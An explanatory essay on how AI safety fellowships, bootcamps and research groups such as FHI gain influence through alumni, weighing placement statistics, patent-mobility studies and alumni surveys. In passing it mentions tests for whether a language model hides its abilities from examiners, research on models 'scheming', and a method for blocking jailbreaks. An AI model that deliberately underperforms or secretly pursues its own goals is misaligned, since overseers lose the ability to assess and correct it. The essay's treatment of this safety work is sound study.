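# How AI safety training programs and research groups gain influence through the people who move on from them

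## The steps from a training program to a changed decision

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or because people lose control of them. A growing number of organizations train people for this work through courses, bootcamps and fellowships. A fellowship lasts weeks to months, is usually paid and mentored, and includes a project for each participant. Few of these organizations build AI models or write laws themselves, and their case to donors rests largely on alumni who go on to work for those who do. Research groups in the field can make a similar case when their staff leave for larger employers.

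Suppose a software engineer takes an evening course on the risks of AI. She applies to a research fellowship, gets in on the second try, and spends three months with a mentor building a test for whether a language model hides its abilities from the people examining it. Her paper helps her get a job at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. A year later, her team runs the test on a model the lab plans to release in two weeks. The model fails, so managers delay the release by two months and change the training.

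A participant's path from a training program to a changed decision has six steps: entering the field, being selected by a program, training, placement (taking the kind of job the program aims for), acting in that job, and changing what the organization does. Most of the benefit, if there is any, comes at the last step.

### What has to hold at each step

At the entry step, the course has to change what a participant does next, compared with what she would have done without it. If she had already read two books on the subject and would have applied to labs that spring anyway, the course did nothing for her career. A program can also bring someone sooner to a job she would have reached anyway. If it gets her there a year earlier, it deserves credit for roughly a year of her work rather than her whole career.

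The fellowship then has to pick the applicants who will do well later. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, says that some programs receive thousands of applications per cohort, so reviewers have very little time for each, and that even the best ways of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with job performance. Picking well also makes the effect of the training harder to measure. A program that admits three applicants in a hundred, all of them already strong, would have impressive alumni even if its three months of training taught them nothing useful. This is a selection effect, a difference in outcomes that comes from whom a program admits and not from what it does for them.

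Training has to give the engineer something she lacked. A new skill makes her better at the work, but a mentor's reference or a well-known fellowship on her CV may only help her get the job over another candidate who would have done it about as well.

A graduate of a training program can be placed only if a post is open and the employer wants her. Some government jobs also require citizenship or a security clearance, which a fellowship cannot provide. Once in the job, she needs the time, access and standing to do the work she trained for. She could be moved to a product team by her second year, or be assigned to test models after managers have already set the launch date.

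Finally, the organization has to do something different because of her work. Her work makes no difference if managers read her result and still ship on time, or if the release would have been delayed anyway because a colleague's test had found the same fault a week earlier. The change also has to be an improvement. A commenter on the funding announcement by Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that runs several training programs, worried that better safety work sometimes just lets companies develop capable models faster.

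### Why a placement is a midpoint

Programs tend to report placements because a job title is easy to look up, while the reason behind a company's decision usually isn't. Suppose 80 of a hypothetical program's 100 fellows take jobs in the field. Half of them would have got there anyway, which leaves 40. A quarter of those 40 land in posts where a decision ever depends on their work, which leaves 10, and in two of those ten cases the organization acts differently as a result. The program can truthfully report a placement rate of 80 percent, but it could report the same rate if its training had led to twenty changed decisions or none.

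A high placement rate can count against a program. Żurek notes that a fellowship that admits people without a strong commitment to the mission may see fewer of them stay in AI safety, but it could make more of a difference to those who do. An organizer who cared only about the placement rate would admit people who were going to enter the field anyway.

Kairos estimates that its most promising participants now have a "time-to-impact" of around 5 to 9 months, compared with the 1 to 3 years it assumed when it started in 2024. As evidence, it describes people "converting" unusually fast, for instance by dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to move into AI safety. These are entries and placements, which are easy to confuse with impact. They may well be good news, but any effects inside an organization would take longer to show.

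Counting placements also treats each one as equal, but many people in the field expect impact to be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for most of the total effect. Kairos assumes this, so it concentrates on the participants it ranks highest, perhaps the top tenth in SPAR (its research program) and the top 30 percent in Pathfinder (its program for university group organizers). If the assumption is right, a program with 50 placements, including one person who gets a dangerous release stopped, has done more than a program with 90 placements and no such person, though the second would rank higher by placement rate.

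Some cases do seem to reach the last step. Anthropic reports that a participant in its own fellowship developed a way to block whole classes of high-risk jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety restrictions) after observing only a handful of attacks. The company says the method became a key component of its safeguards for deployment at ASL-3, one of the tiers in its scheme of protections for more capable models. The fellow did not need a permanent job first, because the lab's own staff were already following the project. This is about as direct as the route gets. However, Anthropic is describing its own program, and its engineers would presumably have built some other defense without the fellow's work. The counterfactual question is again how much worse that defense would have been, and probably only a few people inside the company can answer it.

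### The kinds of program

Introductory courses require the least of participants. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, runs one called AGI Strategy (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do). Bootcamps teach technical skills quickly. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, brings engineers to London for four to five weeks and covers their travel, housing and meals. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, describes it more as preparation for a research program than as a research program itself.

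Participants in a research fellowship produce research. The best-known fellowship is MATS, whose autumn 2026 cohort runs for ten weeks. It has moved to three cohorts a year and offers fellows $5,000 a month to live on, $8,000 a month for computing, and mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several nonprofits (MATS, 2026). So even an independent program introduces its fellows to lab staff, some of whom may later be hiring.

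Policy fellowships work in much the same way. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, hosts people for about three months while each carries out a supervised research project. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) lists a network of experts and a stronger "professional profile" among the fellowship's purposes, so it is meant partly to help people get their next job. Żurek found roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for policy and governance, and her best guess is that the number who finish them each year is in the mid-hundreds.

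Labs also run their own fellowships. More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025, working for four months on questions that Anthropic researchers propose. The company training them is also a likely employer, since over 35 percent of past fellows went on to join it full-time. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, a pilot that runs from September 2026 to February 2027, keeps its fellows more separate from the company. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), they get mentors from OpenAI, a stipend and credits for using its models, but no access to its internal systems, and their workspace is at Constellation, a nonprofit in Berkeley. A fellow in that position can write a useful paper, but changing what OpenAI does looks harder unless a mentor brings the work into the company.

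Most of these programs suit people early in their careers or new to the field. The Anthropic Residency, which opened for applications in autumn 2026, recruits professors, technical founders and very senior engineers. Anthropic pays them at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year for six weeks to six months, and aims to enable each of them to continue in AI research full-time, at the company or elsewhere (Anthropic, 2026). If seniority brings influence over decisions, participants may skip several years of the engineer's path, though they also had many other ways to enter the field.

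Few people attend only one program. A commenter under the forum post *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* described the usual route: take an introductory course, apply to the competitive paid fellowships in case one accepts them, do an unpaid program such as SPAR, then apply to the paid ones again. Program pages support this. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, from a fellowship in Cambridge, England, includes a researcher who had already completed two others, MATS and LASR Labs. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, from a policy institute, includes an engineer who had just finished MATS. When such a person takes a job at a lab, two or three programs can each accurately count the placement.

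### Where they are going

Alumni go on to many kinds of work. Some stay in nonprofits or universities, and some start organizations such as Apollo Research, which came out of MATS and tests AI models. But the argument that programs gain influence through their alumni depends on three destinations, because people there can affect what happens to the most capable models.

At a frontier lab, the decisions include when to release a model, what safeguards to put around it and how to train the next one. The second destination is the government safety institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American institute was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It evaluates models for safety and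 capabilities. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that it also has a part in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. An evaluator's influence there depends on someone reading the findings. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that Congress began asking in August 2026 why the center had stopped publishing its safety reports. Without published reports, few people outside the government would know about an alum's testing there, however good it was.

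The third destination is policy, a loose category that includes drafting and analysis for legislators and ministries, research at think tanks, lobbying, and work on the labs' internal rules. When this work has an effect, it changes the wording of a law, a standard or a company policy, usually one that many people have helped shape.

### How many people, and how much money

Żurek reports that 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to finish research fellowships in 2026. A 2025 estimate put the field at about 1,100 full-time workers, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. On those figures, the fellowships produce about two people a year for every person already employed in the field. This ratio is relevant to whether the field is short of people or of jobs.

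Neither number is very reliable. The 2025 estimate covers only organizations that its compiler could identify as working on AI safety, and he judged their staff numbers from their websites. It therefore misses people who do the same work in a university department or a company without using the label, and critics noted that it left out many Chinese groups. It listed 10 people at one center in Berkeley, where a researcher put the real figure at about 18. It also overcounted in places. It listed 25 people at a Cambridge institute, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of them were relevant. On balance the total is probably too low. Żurek regards a count from 2023 as the last good one and asks for somebody to make another. The 2,000 fellowship places represent fewer than 2,000 people if some fellows do two programs in a year, and an unknown share of fellows go back to a degree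 or a previous job.

Demand for places is rising faster than any estimate of the field's size. SPAR's applications rose from 2,400 in one round to 6,000 in another six months later. Kairos thinks that many of the additional applicants are weaker and that the number of strong ones has grown more slowly. It expected to accept well over 500 of them, or somewhat more than 8 percent. Żurek finds that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, while a roadmap that Larkin cites gives 3 to 10 percent for the selective full-time programs and about 1.6 percent for Anthropic's. Such strict selection could explain much of what alumni go on to achieve, so a program's alumni record is weak evidence of how well it teaches.

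Donors are still funding growth. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $50 million to Kairos over two years. Kairos grew from three employees in January of that year to 12 by the time it announced the grant. The grant gives this one training organization $25 million a year, two and a half times CAISSI's annual allocation, which the Associated Press reports as $10 million. Żurek thinks Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money in AI safety. If so, a mistake by it about what happens after placement would affect much of the field.

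## What researchers carry with them when they change employer

When the engineer from the earlier example joins a frontier lab, she could bring skill that is hard to write down, views about which problems matter, ties to former colleagues, and a credential that employers trust. A training program can supply any of these, as can several years in a research group. They affect the new employer's work in different ways, and the reasons they can fail also differ.

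### Skill, views, ties and credentials

When a researcher joins a new lab, her colleagues can read her paper on testing models for hidden abilities. The paper won't teach them everything she learned from getting the test wrong, such as which prompts set off false alarms, or how to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming or can't do the task. People pass on this tacit knowledge mostly by working on problems together. It could save her new team months, provided that her manager puts her on the right project and her methods work with the lab's tools. If half the team trained under the same mentor, though, she adds capacity but little new knowledge.

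A researcher's views matter most when she has some choice over what to work on. If she thinks hidden abilities are a bigger danger than jailbreaks, she will propose different tests and argue for different hires. But an employer that wants her skills may not want her opinion that it should delay its next model. She could keep that opinion and lose the argument, or change her mind after two years among well-paid colleagues who disagree with her.

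The views researchers bring with them could also be mistaken. Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes researchers who worry about the study of "scheming", where an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They argue that a small, tight-knit set of authors produces most of this work and could repeat the errors of the ape language research of fifty years ago. A lab that recruits from this group may hire several people with the same bias, then take their agreement as confirmation.

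Existing relationships save researchers time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for his own team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" with someone he already knows, because he has to check a stranger from scratch. At a lab, the engineer could ask her old mentor to look for holes in a test before her team relies on it. Confidentiality is the main obstacle to this kind of help. Starting around 2022, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI restricted what staff could publish and post online. One former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewing drafts, and said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. He was talking about papers and blog posts, but someone used to that kind of review would presumably also be careful when talking to a former colleague.

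A researcher's credential matters most before she starts and in her first few months. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's, so a hiring manager can treat a place there as evidence of ability. After a year, her colleagues have seen her work and no longer need that evidence. The credential therefore affects what the lab does only indirectly, for instance by getting her access to an unreleased model sooner. It is also weak evidence of some skills that matter in the job, such as persuading a product manager to delay a launch.

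### Evidence from inventors who changed firms

Much of the research on how knowledge moves with people relies on patents. A patent cites relevant earlier patents, so when an engineer changes firms, researchers can check whether the new employer starts citing the old employer's patents. The measure is rough because patent examiners add some of the citations, but it allows comparisons across many firms.

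*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) studied engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. Hiring was more likely to transfer knowledge if the new employer depended less on its own past work, if the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and if the engineer worked outside the firm's core technologies. Moves within a country and moves across borders transferred knowledge about equally well. A companion paper by Song and colleagues found that engineers from the United States who joined Korean and Taiwanese semiconductor firms also built on what their former employers knew. Song and colleagues conclude that hiring is more useful for exploring unfamiliar technology than for reinforcing what a firm already does well.

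A fellow who takes the usual route into a frontier lab, for example by spending months learning Anthropic's methods from an Anthropic mentor and then joining Anthropic, may be very productive there. But she is less likely to bring new knowledge than someone who has spent ten years certifying aircraft software. Trainees' overlap with the company may also extend beyond any one fellowship. Many have recently taken up mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. The publication Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge misguided and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and the grantmakers around it. If he is right, some of these trainees would bring Anthropic's own preferences back to it.

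The finding about core technologies is harder to apply. A safety team may be the kind of side area where a newcomer's knowledge gets used, while others in the company decide when to release the model. A young government institute looks more promising in at least one respect, because it has less past work to depend on.

Even when a firm uses what a recruit knows, the knowledge may stay with her. In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal compared how often firms cited a recruit's earlier patents before and after hiring her, using a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change that would probably have happened without the move. Firms' use of the earlier inventions roughly tripled, rising by about 202 percent on average, but the recruit's own use of her ideas accounted for almost half of the increase. Singh and Agrawal expected her share to shrink as colleagues learned from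 her, but it stayed high for a surprisingly long time. If safety work is similar, a lab that loses a specialist after 18 months may lose much of what it hired her for.

Knowledge also flows back to the places people leave. Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006), in *Gone but not forgotten*, estimated that about 50 percent more of a mobile inventor's new knowledge reached the place where the inventor used to live than if the inventor had never lived there. Much of this flow went through former workplaces, which they attribute to personal relationships that outlasted the job rather than to companies' systems for managing knowledge. The effect was nearly twice as large between fields as within a field. A plausible reason is that people in different fields may hear about each other's work only through friendship, while people in the same field can also hear about it at conferences.

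Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, studied the firms that people left. A departing employee takes her skill away, which should hurt the old employer, but she may also open a line of communication between the two firms, which should help it. They used these opposite predictions to separate the effect of ties from the effect of skill. Semiconductor firms that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the firms that had hired them, so some knowledge did come back. The effect was weaker when the two firms were close together, presumably because engineers had other ways to learn what nearby firms were doing. The increase in citations doesn't mean that the old firms gained overall, since they had also lost the engineers' skill.

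### Where grant-funded researchers go

Most people who train in research never become inventors who move between firms. In *Wrapping it up in a person*, Zolas, Goldschlag and colleagues (2015) followed a broader group by matching grant payroll records from eight large public universities in the American Midwest with Census Bureau data on employers. Their sample was 3,197 graduate students who worked on research grants, received doctorates between 2009 and 2011, and then took jobs elsewhere. In the year after leaving, 57.1 percent worked in academia (presumably many of them as postdocs), 38.7 percent in industry and 4.1 percent in government.

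Fewer than half of the graduates who went into industry worked for firms that do their own research and development, but the graduates tended to join large, well-paying employers. Just over half worked at sites where payroll exceeded $100,000 per worker, compared with 8.3 percent of the American workforce. About 13 percent took jobs within 50 miles of their university.

"Wrapping It Up in a Person" takes its title from Oppenheimer's remark that the best way to send knowledge is to wrap it up in a person. Zolas and colleagues tracked where graduates went to work, but they had no data on whether employers used what the graduates knew, and they say their results are not causal. They also lost track of anyone who left the United States. That gap would be more serious in AI safety, where a researcher can train in London and take a job in San Francisco. A payroll record also names the employer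 without showing whether the person tests models for dangerous abilities or improves a shopping assistant.

### What carries over to AI safety

AI safety researchers file few patents, so nobody can use patents to trace their knowledge as Song and colleagues did for engineers. Citations between papers are the obvious substitute, but they would miss a lot because some researchers publish mainly on LessWrong, an internet forum, and labs leave much of their work unpublished. If a recruit improves a lab's internal test, the only trace may be in code that outsiders can't see.

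The findings on skill probably apply best to AI safety, since a lab hires a safety researcher for much the same reason a chip maker hires a rival's engineer: for what they can do. But the patent studies don't cover recruits who think their employer should slow down. A researcher who wants to hold back a profitable model has a harder case to make than an engineer with a better way to etch silicon, which the firm already wants. The engineer's success is therefore little evidence that the researcher will succeed.

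The findings on ties should be discounted somewhat for AI safety, because both effects were smaller where people had other ways to hear from each other. AI safety researchers have many such ways, since they cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area and often share offices, friends and homes. One more move from a Berkeley nonprofit to a lab 13 miles away probably adds little to what each side already hears about the other. A move from machine learning into a ministry, or from a lab to a country with few safety researchers, could add much more.

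### The Future of Humanity Institute's former members

People also move on from research groups, usually after years instead of months. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, and AI became one of its main subjects. It closed in April 2024. Sandberg (2024), a member of the institute, tells its story in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

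FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years and grew to around 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. It hired people on two- or three-year contracts because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. Sandberg guesses that it extended about 30 percent of those contracts, which means about seven in ten hires would have needed another job within three years. In 2018 it also began to train people more deliberately, with a two-year program for young researchers and scholarships for doctoral students. So although FHI was not a training program, it produced alumni steadily, and most of them had worked there much longer than a fellowship lasts.

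Some of FHI's people built new institutions. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to start a program on AI governance, which became FHI's largest team. In 2021 the team left the university to escape its bureaucracy and became GovAI, which now runs fellowships of its own. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and was its first executive director. He presumably brought knowledge of how to run such a place as much as any research finding. One FHI member told Sandberg that no template exists for copying the institute, and that a manager who reproduced its structure without the people and the culture would be practicing a cargo cult. This is a strong claim about tacit knowledge, and fondness for the institute may have influenced it.

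Sandberg names dozens of members but doesn't list where each went next, though some of their careers are public. Dafoe moved to Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who was on the governance team at its launch, worked at OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute. Jan Leike, who was doing technical safety work at FHI in 2016, later led alignment research at OpenAI (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend) and left for Anthropic in 2024. These three went to labs and a government institute, two of the three kinds of destination that matter most to the argument about influence. But they are also the alumni people are most likely to have heard of, and without a full list of members and their later jobs, it's hard to say how typical they are.

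It is also hard to separate the influence of these people from the influence FHI already had by other means. Demis Hassabis spoke at FHI's conference on machine intelligence in January 2011, when DeepMind was new, and attendees received an early manuscript of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The published version became a bestseller in 2014. FHI's views had therefore reached at least one founder of a frontier lab years before Dafoe went to work there. FHI's closing statement correctly notes that leading AI labs and government agencies now pursue topics that once struggled for a place in a single philosophy department, but those topics could have reached them through either former staff or a book. To show that former staff made a difference, one would have to point to things a book can't supply, such as research skill or a colleague to call for advice.

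### Anthropic, a team that left together

GovAI's people left Oxford as a team. Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI as a team, on a much larger scale, and started the company in 2021. Dario Amodei, who had run research at OpenAI, became chief executive, and his sister Daniela, who had led its work on safety and policy, became president. Another founder, Ben Mann, had been an engineer there (Fletcher and Khan, *Pathways to AGI*, 2026). Several of the founders had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time.

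Unlike a lone recruit, members of a team that moves together already know how to work with each other. Much of their tacit knowledge is spread across the group, so they don't have to teach it to strangers. They also have no existing management to win over. Dario Amodei has said that he and his co-founders believed that models would keep improving as developers put more computing power into them, and that the models would also need work on safety. In their own company, the founders could hire people who agreed with both beliefs and write the second into its rules. An individual safety researcher who joins an established lab has far less freedom to do this.

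When they moved, the founders also took with them the skill of building very large models, and they used it to create another frontier lab. People still disagree about whether this was good for safety. Supporters can say that people who take the risks seriously now decide what one of the leading labs trains and releases. Critics can answer that another strong competitor gives every lab a reason to hurry. Three FHI researchers, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, had modeled this kind of race in 2016 and found that developers may put speed ahead of caution when the winner takes all. To settle the question, we would need to know how OpenAI would have behaved if the founders had stayed and Anthropic had never existed, which nobody can observe.

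OpenAI replaced some of what it lost. Leike arrived in 2021, around the time the Anthropic founders were leaving, and ran alignment research there for about three years before joining them at Anthropic.

### What the group left behind loses

OpenAI could afford to hire again, but a nonprofit with a dozen staff may not find another person who can run the project. It may also lose the people it most wants to keep. In *Markets for Inventors*, Palomeras and Melero found that the quality of an IBM inventor's work was one of the things that predicted whether another firm would hire them away. IBM had many other inventors, but in a small safety group, the person whose papers attract a lab may be the only one who fully understands the method.

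A researcher who changes employer is often a mentor too. Fellowships may not suffer much, because programs such as MATS use mentors from AI labs, and a researcher who joins a lab can keep taking fellows. Junior colleagues at her old group lose more, because a call every two weeks is a poor substitute for someone at the next desk who can tell them that an experiment is measuring the wrong thing.

FHI's last years are an extreme example. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring, so it could not replace anyone who left. The institute still had much of the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy had granted it in 2018, because the faculty could process only so many hires before the freeze and none could be made after it. Lead researchers left, and so did most of a promising group of junior ones. Sandberg is proud of the institute's "impressive alumni network",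 but he writes that the departures "severely reduced the Institute". In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute's farewell statement, quoted in Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, referred to "increasing administrative headwinds" from the faculty.

The hiring freeze was the main cause of FHI's closure, so it would be unfair to blame alumni. A group that can hire freely from many applicants would recover much better from the same departures. A project can also continue after its leader leaves. Robert Long began a program at FHI on digital minds, which covers, among other things, whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. He later co-founded Eleos AI, a nonprofit working on the same subject.

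Hiring by the labs can increase the total amount of safety work and still weaken outside scrutiny, because it reduces the number of independent evaluators. Suppose twenty people outside the labs can run a serious test for hidden abilities, and five of them take lab jobs. The labs' own testing improves, but a quarter of the people who could have told the public that a lab's test was flawed now need that lab's permission to speak, or at least depend on it for their salary. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for discussing the downsides.

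People also move from the labs to outside groups. A founder and several researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, came from frontier labs. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the American government's testing center. Jacob Hilton, who now runs the Alignment Research Center, was also a researcher at OpenAI. Some of the skill that outsiders use to check the labs therefore came from the labs, and a count of evaluators lost to the labs should subtract the people who left the labs to join evaluators.

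The common reply to worries about losing people is that they stay in touch. Agrawal and colleagues and Corredoira and Rosenkopf give this some support. A former colleague at a lab can suggest which experiments are worth running, or warn that a method has stopped working on newer models. But these studies relied on patents, which are public by law. A semiconductor firm that lost an engineer could read about the new employer's inventions whether or not anyone stayed friends, so the tie mostly had to draw the firm's attention to them. A lab researcher, by contrast, has often promised not to share what a nonprofit would most like to learn from her.

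Personal ties can also compromise evaluations of labs. An evaluator might hesitate to publish a damning result about a team that her former office mate runs. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled these relationships in good faith, but close friendships between evaluators and lab staff at the very least look like a conflict of interest.

Several of FHI's junior researchers went on secondment to government, where they advised on technology policy. The home group loses less this way than when someone leaves permanently, because a secondment lasts for a fixed period and the researcher can return with her new contacts. However, someone who is in government for only six months may have left by the time a decision comes up.

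## Where alumni go and how programs find out

Once a fellow leaves, her program can no longer see what she is doing. To find out, it can send her a survey, look her up online by hand or with software, or share records with other organizations that know her. Each method misses some alumni, and probably misses more of those who left the field than of those who stayed.

### Surveys

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people, or 46 percent, replied. Of these, 49 percent said they were working or interning on alignment or control (control means limiting the harm a misaligned AI system could do), and 29 percent said they were doing alignment research independently. MATS combined the two groups and reported a total of 78 percent.

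A response rate of 46 percent implies about 157 alumni, so about 85 people didn't reply. The 78 percent of respondents who worked on alignment were 56 people. The share among all alumni was therefore between 36 percent (56 of 157), if none of the 85 worked on alignment, and 90 percent (141 of 157), if all of them did.

More generally, suppose a fraction r of alumni reply and a share p of those work in the field. The true share is rp + (1 − r)q, where q is the share among alumni who didn't reply. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, the range of possible values for the true share is 1 − r wide, whatever p is. For MATS that is 54 percentage points. A program that got replies from 90 percent of its alumni would have a range of only 10 points.

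Neither end of the MATS range is likely. Alumni who have left the field for a job at a bank, for example, have little reason to fill in a form about alignment research, which suggests that the true share was below 78 percent. But a lab researcher with a paper due may ignore the form too. The true share would match the reported 78 percent only if the people who didn't reply were as likely as the respondents to work on alignment. If they were half as likely, it was about 57 percent.

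When the numbers are this small, a few people can change a result a lot. MATS first reported that 7 percent of respondents were working on AI capabilities, meaning that they were helping to make models more powerful. It later corrected this to 1.4 percent, which is one person instead of five. Of the four it removed, two had not finished the program by the report's cutoff date, and two had first answered in September 2024, too late for the rest of the analysis. MATS notes that adding the two late respondents back would give 4.1 percent, but that this would be misleading because it had also left out several other people who answered late. The correction looks right.

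An unsigned analysis of MATS's admissions refers to a newer alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents. The analysis's figures contradict each other, so it is useful only as a sign that MATS ran the survey. In autumn 2026, a member of the MATS team wrote in a comment on Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) that an updated impact analysis was in progress. Thomas-Walters, a professional evaluator, had audited 17 programs and found that only two published a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

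ML4Good, which runs residential bootcamps, replied to the same audit by publishing an impact assessment that it had shown only to a funder. According to ML4Good's comment, the assessment gives a response rate, tries to extrapolate to the alumni who didn't respond, and uses outcome measures that ML4Good chose before sending out the survey. Choosing the measures in advance stops a program from looking at the replies and then picking the definition of success that gives the best number.

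### Looking people up by hand

A program can look up the careers of alumni who don't answer surveys. Arb Research did this for its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, looking up 101 people from three camps specifically to counter the bias in survey replies. It recorded each person's involvement in AI safety research before and after the camp. Most placement figures cover only the time after a program, so they give the program the same credit for someone who was already doing the work when she arrived as for someone who started afterward.

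Searching for alumni also leaves gaps. Some have no public profile, and others have names too common to identify them by. Even when a profile turns up, it may not show what the person works on, since a title such as "member of technical staff" can cover both safety and capabilities work.

Profiles also go out of date, and so do the lists that programs make from them. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 former fellows and their employers. It lists Claire Dennis at GovAI, though a longer profile on the same page says she now works on AI governance at Microsoft. Another entry puts someone at the US AI Safety Institute, which has been renamed. These errors matter little on a page meant to impress applicants, but they would matter more in a count of alumni in nonprofits, companies and government, because a move from GovAI to Microsoft changes the category.

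### Clay's dataset of 647 alumni

In the largest search of this kind, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay went through the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships to find out how often people do more than one. He considered all nine "late-stage", meaning that they could lead directly to a job.

| Fellowship | Did another one before | Did another one after | Did any other, out of all profiles |
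|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 33 | 15 | 45 of 218 (20.6%) |
| GovAI | 15 | 12 | 24 of 118 (20.3%) |
| ERA | 8 | 17 | 25 of 84 (29.8%) |
| Pivotal | 8 | 10 | 17 of 67 (25.4%) |
| Talos | 11 | 12 | 20 of 62 (32.3%) |
| Apart | 6 | 9 | 11 of 52 (21.2%) |
| PIBBSS | 5 | 3 | 8 of 31 (25.8%) |
| Tarbell | 1 | 0 | 1 of 21 (4.8%) |
| IAPS | 4 | 0 | 4 of 12 (33.3%) |
| All | 80 | 72 | 139 of 647 (21.5%) |

About one person in five had done at least one other fellowship, and at least 13 people had done one before and another after. Adding up the programs' placement figures therefore counts some people more than once and makes the total for the field too high.

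More than a tenth of alumni went on to another fellowship after one that was supposed to be the last step, which surprised Clay and looked inefficient to him. A commenter replied that a fellowship is a few months of funding and mentorship for a career change, and that some people need three months while others need six. The data can't settle this because it doesn't show which fellows are still learning and which are filling time until a job comes up.

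Fellows also tend to do the programs at different stages of their training. ERA fellows were about twice as likely to do another fellowship afterward as to have done one before, while the reverse was true for MATS fellows. Counting jobs six months after each program ended would therefore make ERA look worse than MATS, even if it had served its fellows just as well, because more ERA fellows would still be in training.

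Clay also counted moves between pairs of programs, in either direction. On the technical side, MATS had 13 moves to or from SPAR, 9 with AI Safety Camp and 7 with ARENA. On the governance side, GovAI had 13 with ERA, 9 with IAPS and 7 with Talos, though it has about half as many profiles as MATS. The next most common moves were between MATS and ERA (6), Apart and SPAR (5), GovAI and Pivotal (4), and MATS and Talos (4). ERA is unusual in having strong ties to both the technical and governance sides.

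These counts don't entirely agree with the table. Nine people moved between GovAI and IAPS, but only four of the 12 IAPS alumni in the table did any other fellowship, so some people who list IAPS on their profiles must be missing from its row. The rows also add up to 665, presumably because some people appear under two fellowships. None of this affects the main finding that a substantial minority of people do several programs, but the figures for the smaller programs are unreliable.

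Clay's data includes only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimates is about a third to a half of all alumni. Other published totals are consistent with that estimate. He found 84 profiles for ERA, which has had more than 200 fellows, and 67 for Pivotal, which has 129 alumni. He describes his choice of fellowships as somewhat arbitrary, and they differ a lot. PIBBSS looks for people with PhDs, while others welcome newcomers, and Talos and Tarbell focus more on job placement than on research.

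People are also less likely to list a less prestigious program. This weakens his conclusion that these programs mostly recruit people from outside the usual route, which he based on the low share with an earlier fellowship (12.4 percent). That share could equally be low because people delete early steps from their profiles once they have something better to show. The share with a later fellowship is probably too low as well, because the data includes people who were still in their fellowship.

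In this project, Clay estimated that about 80 percent of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He calls the figure directional. He produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgment to decide who counted. When a commenter asked for his definition, he said he hadn't had a formal one and was "eyeballing it a bit". Several readers found the number surprisingly high.

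The calculation used for the MATS survey applies here too. If Clay's profiles cover half of all alumni, the true share who stayed in AI safety could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent, and if they cover a third, from 27 to 93 percent. An alum who has left the field to work on shopping software may well omit a three-month fellowship from her profile, so the people he couldn't find were probably less likely to have stayed. Clay is somewhat reassured that MATS reports a similar rate for its own alumni, but the similarity is weaker evidence if both figures leave out the same kind of person.

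### Automated searches with a human check

Because manual searches take a long time, Kairos gave an AI agent the records of everyone who had been through its programs and asked it to find those who now work full-time in AI safety. Staff then checked the job and employer of each person the agent found, and confirmed that about 80 worked full-time at AI safety or policy organizations that Kairos would consider mission-aligned.

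The manual check removes people the agent included by mistake but doesn't add people it missed, so Kairos is probably right to call its estimate conservative. Kairos could find out how conservative it is by taking a random sample of 50 people the agent passed over and looking them up by hand. If five of them had qualifying jobs, and the agent had passed over 1,000 people in total, the real number would be nearer 180 than 80.

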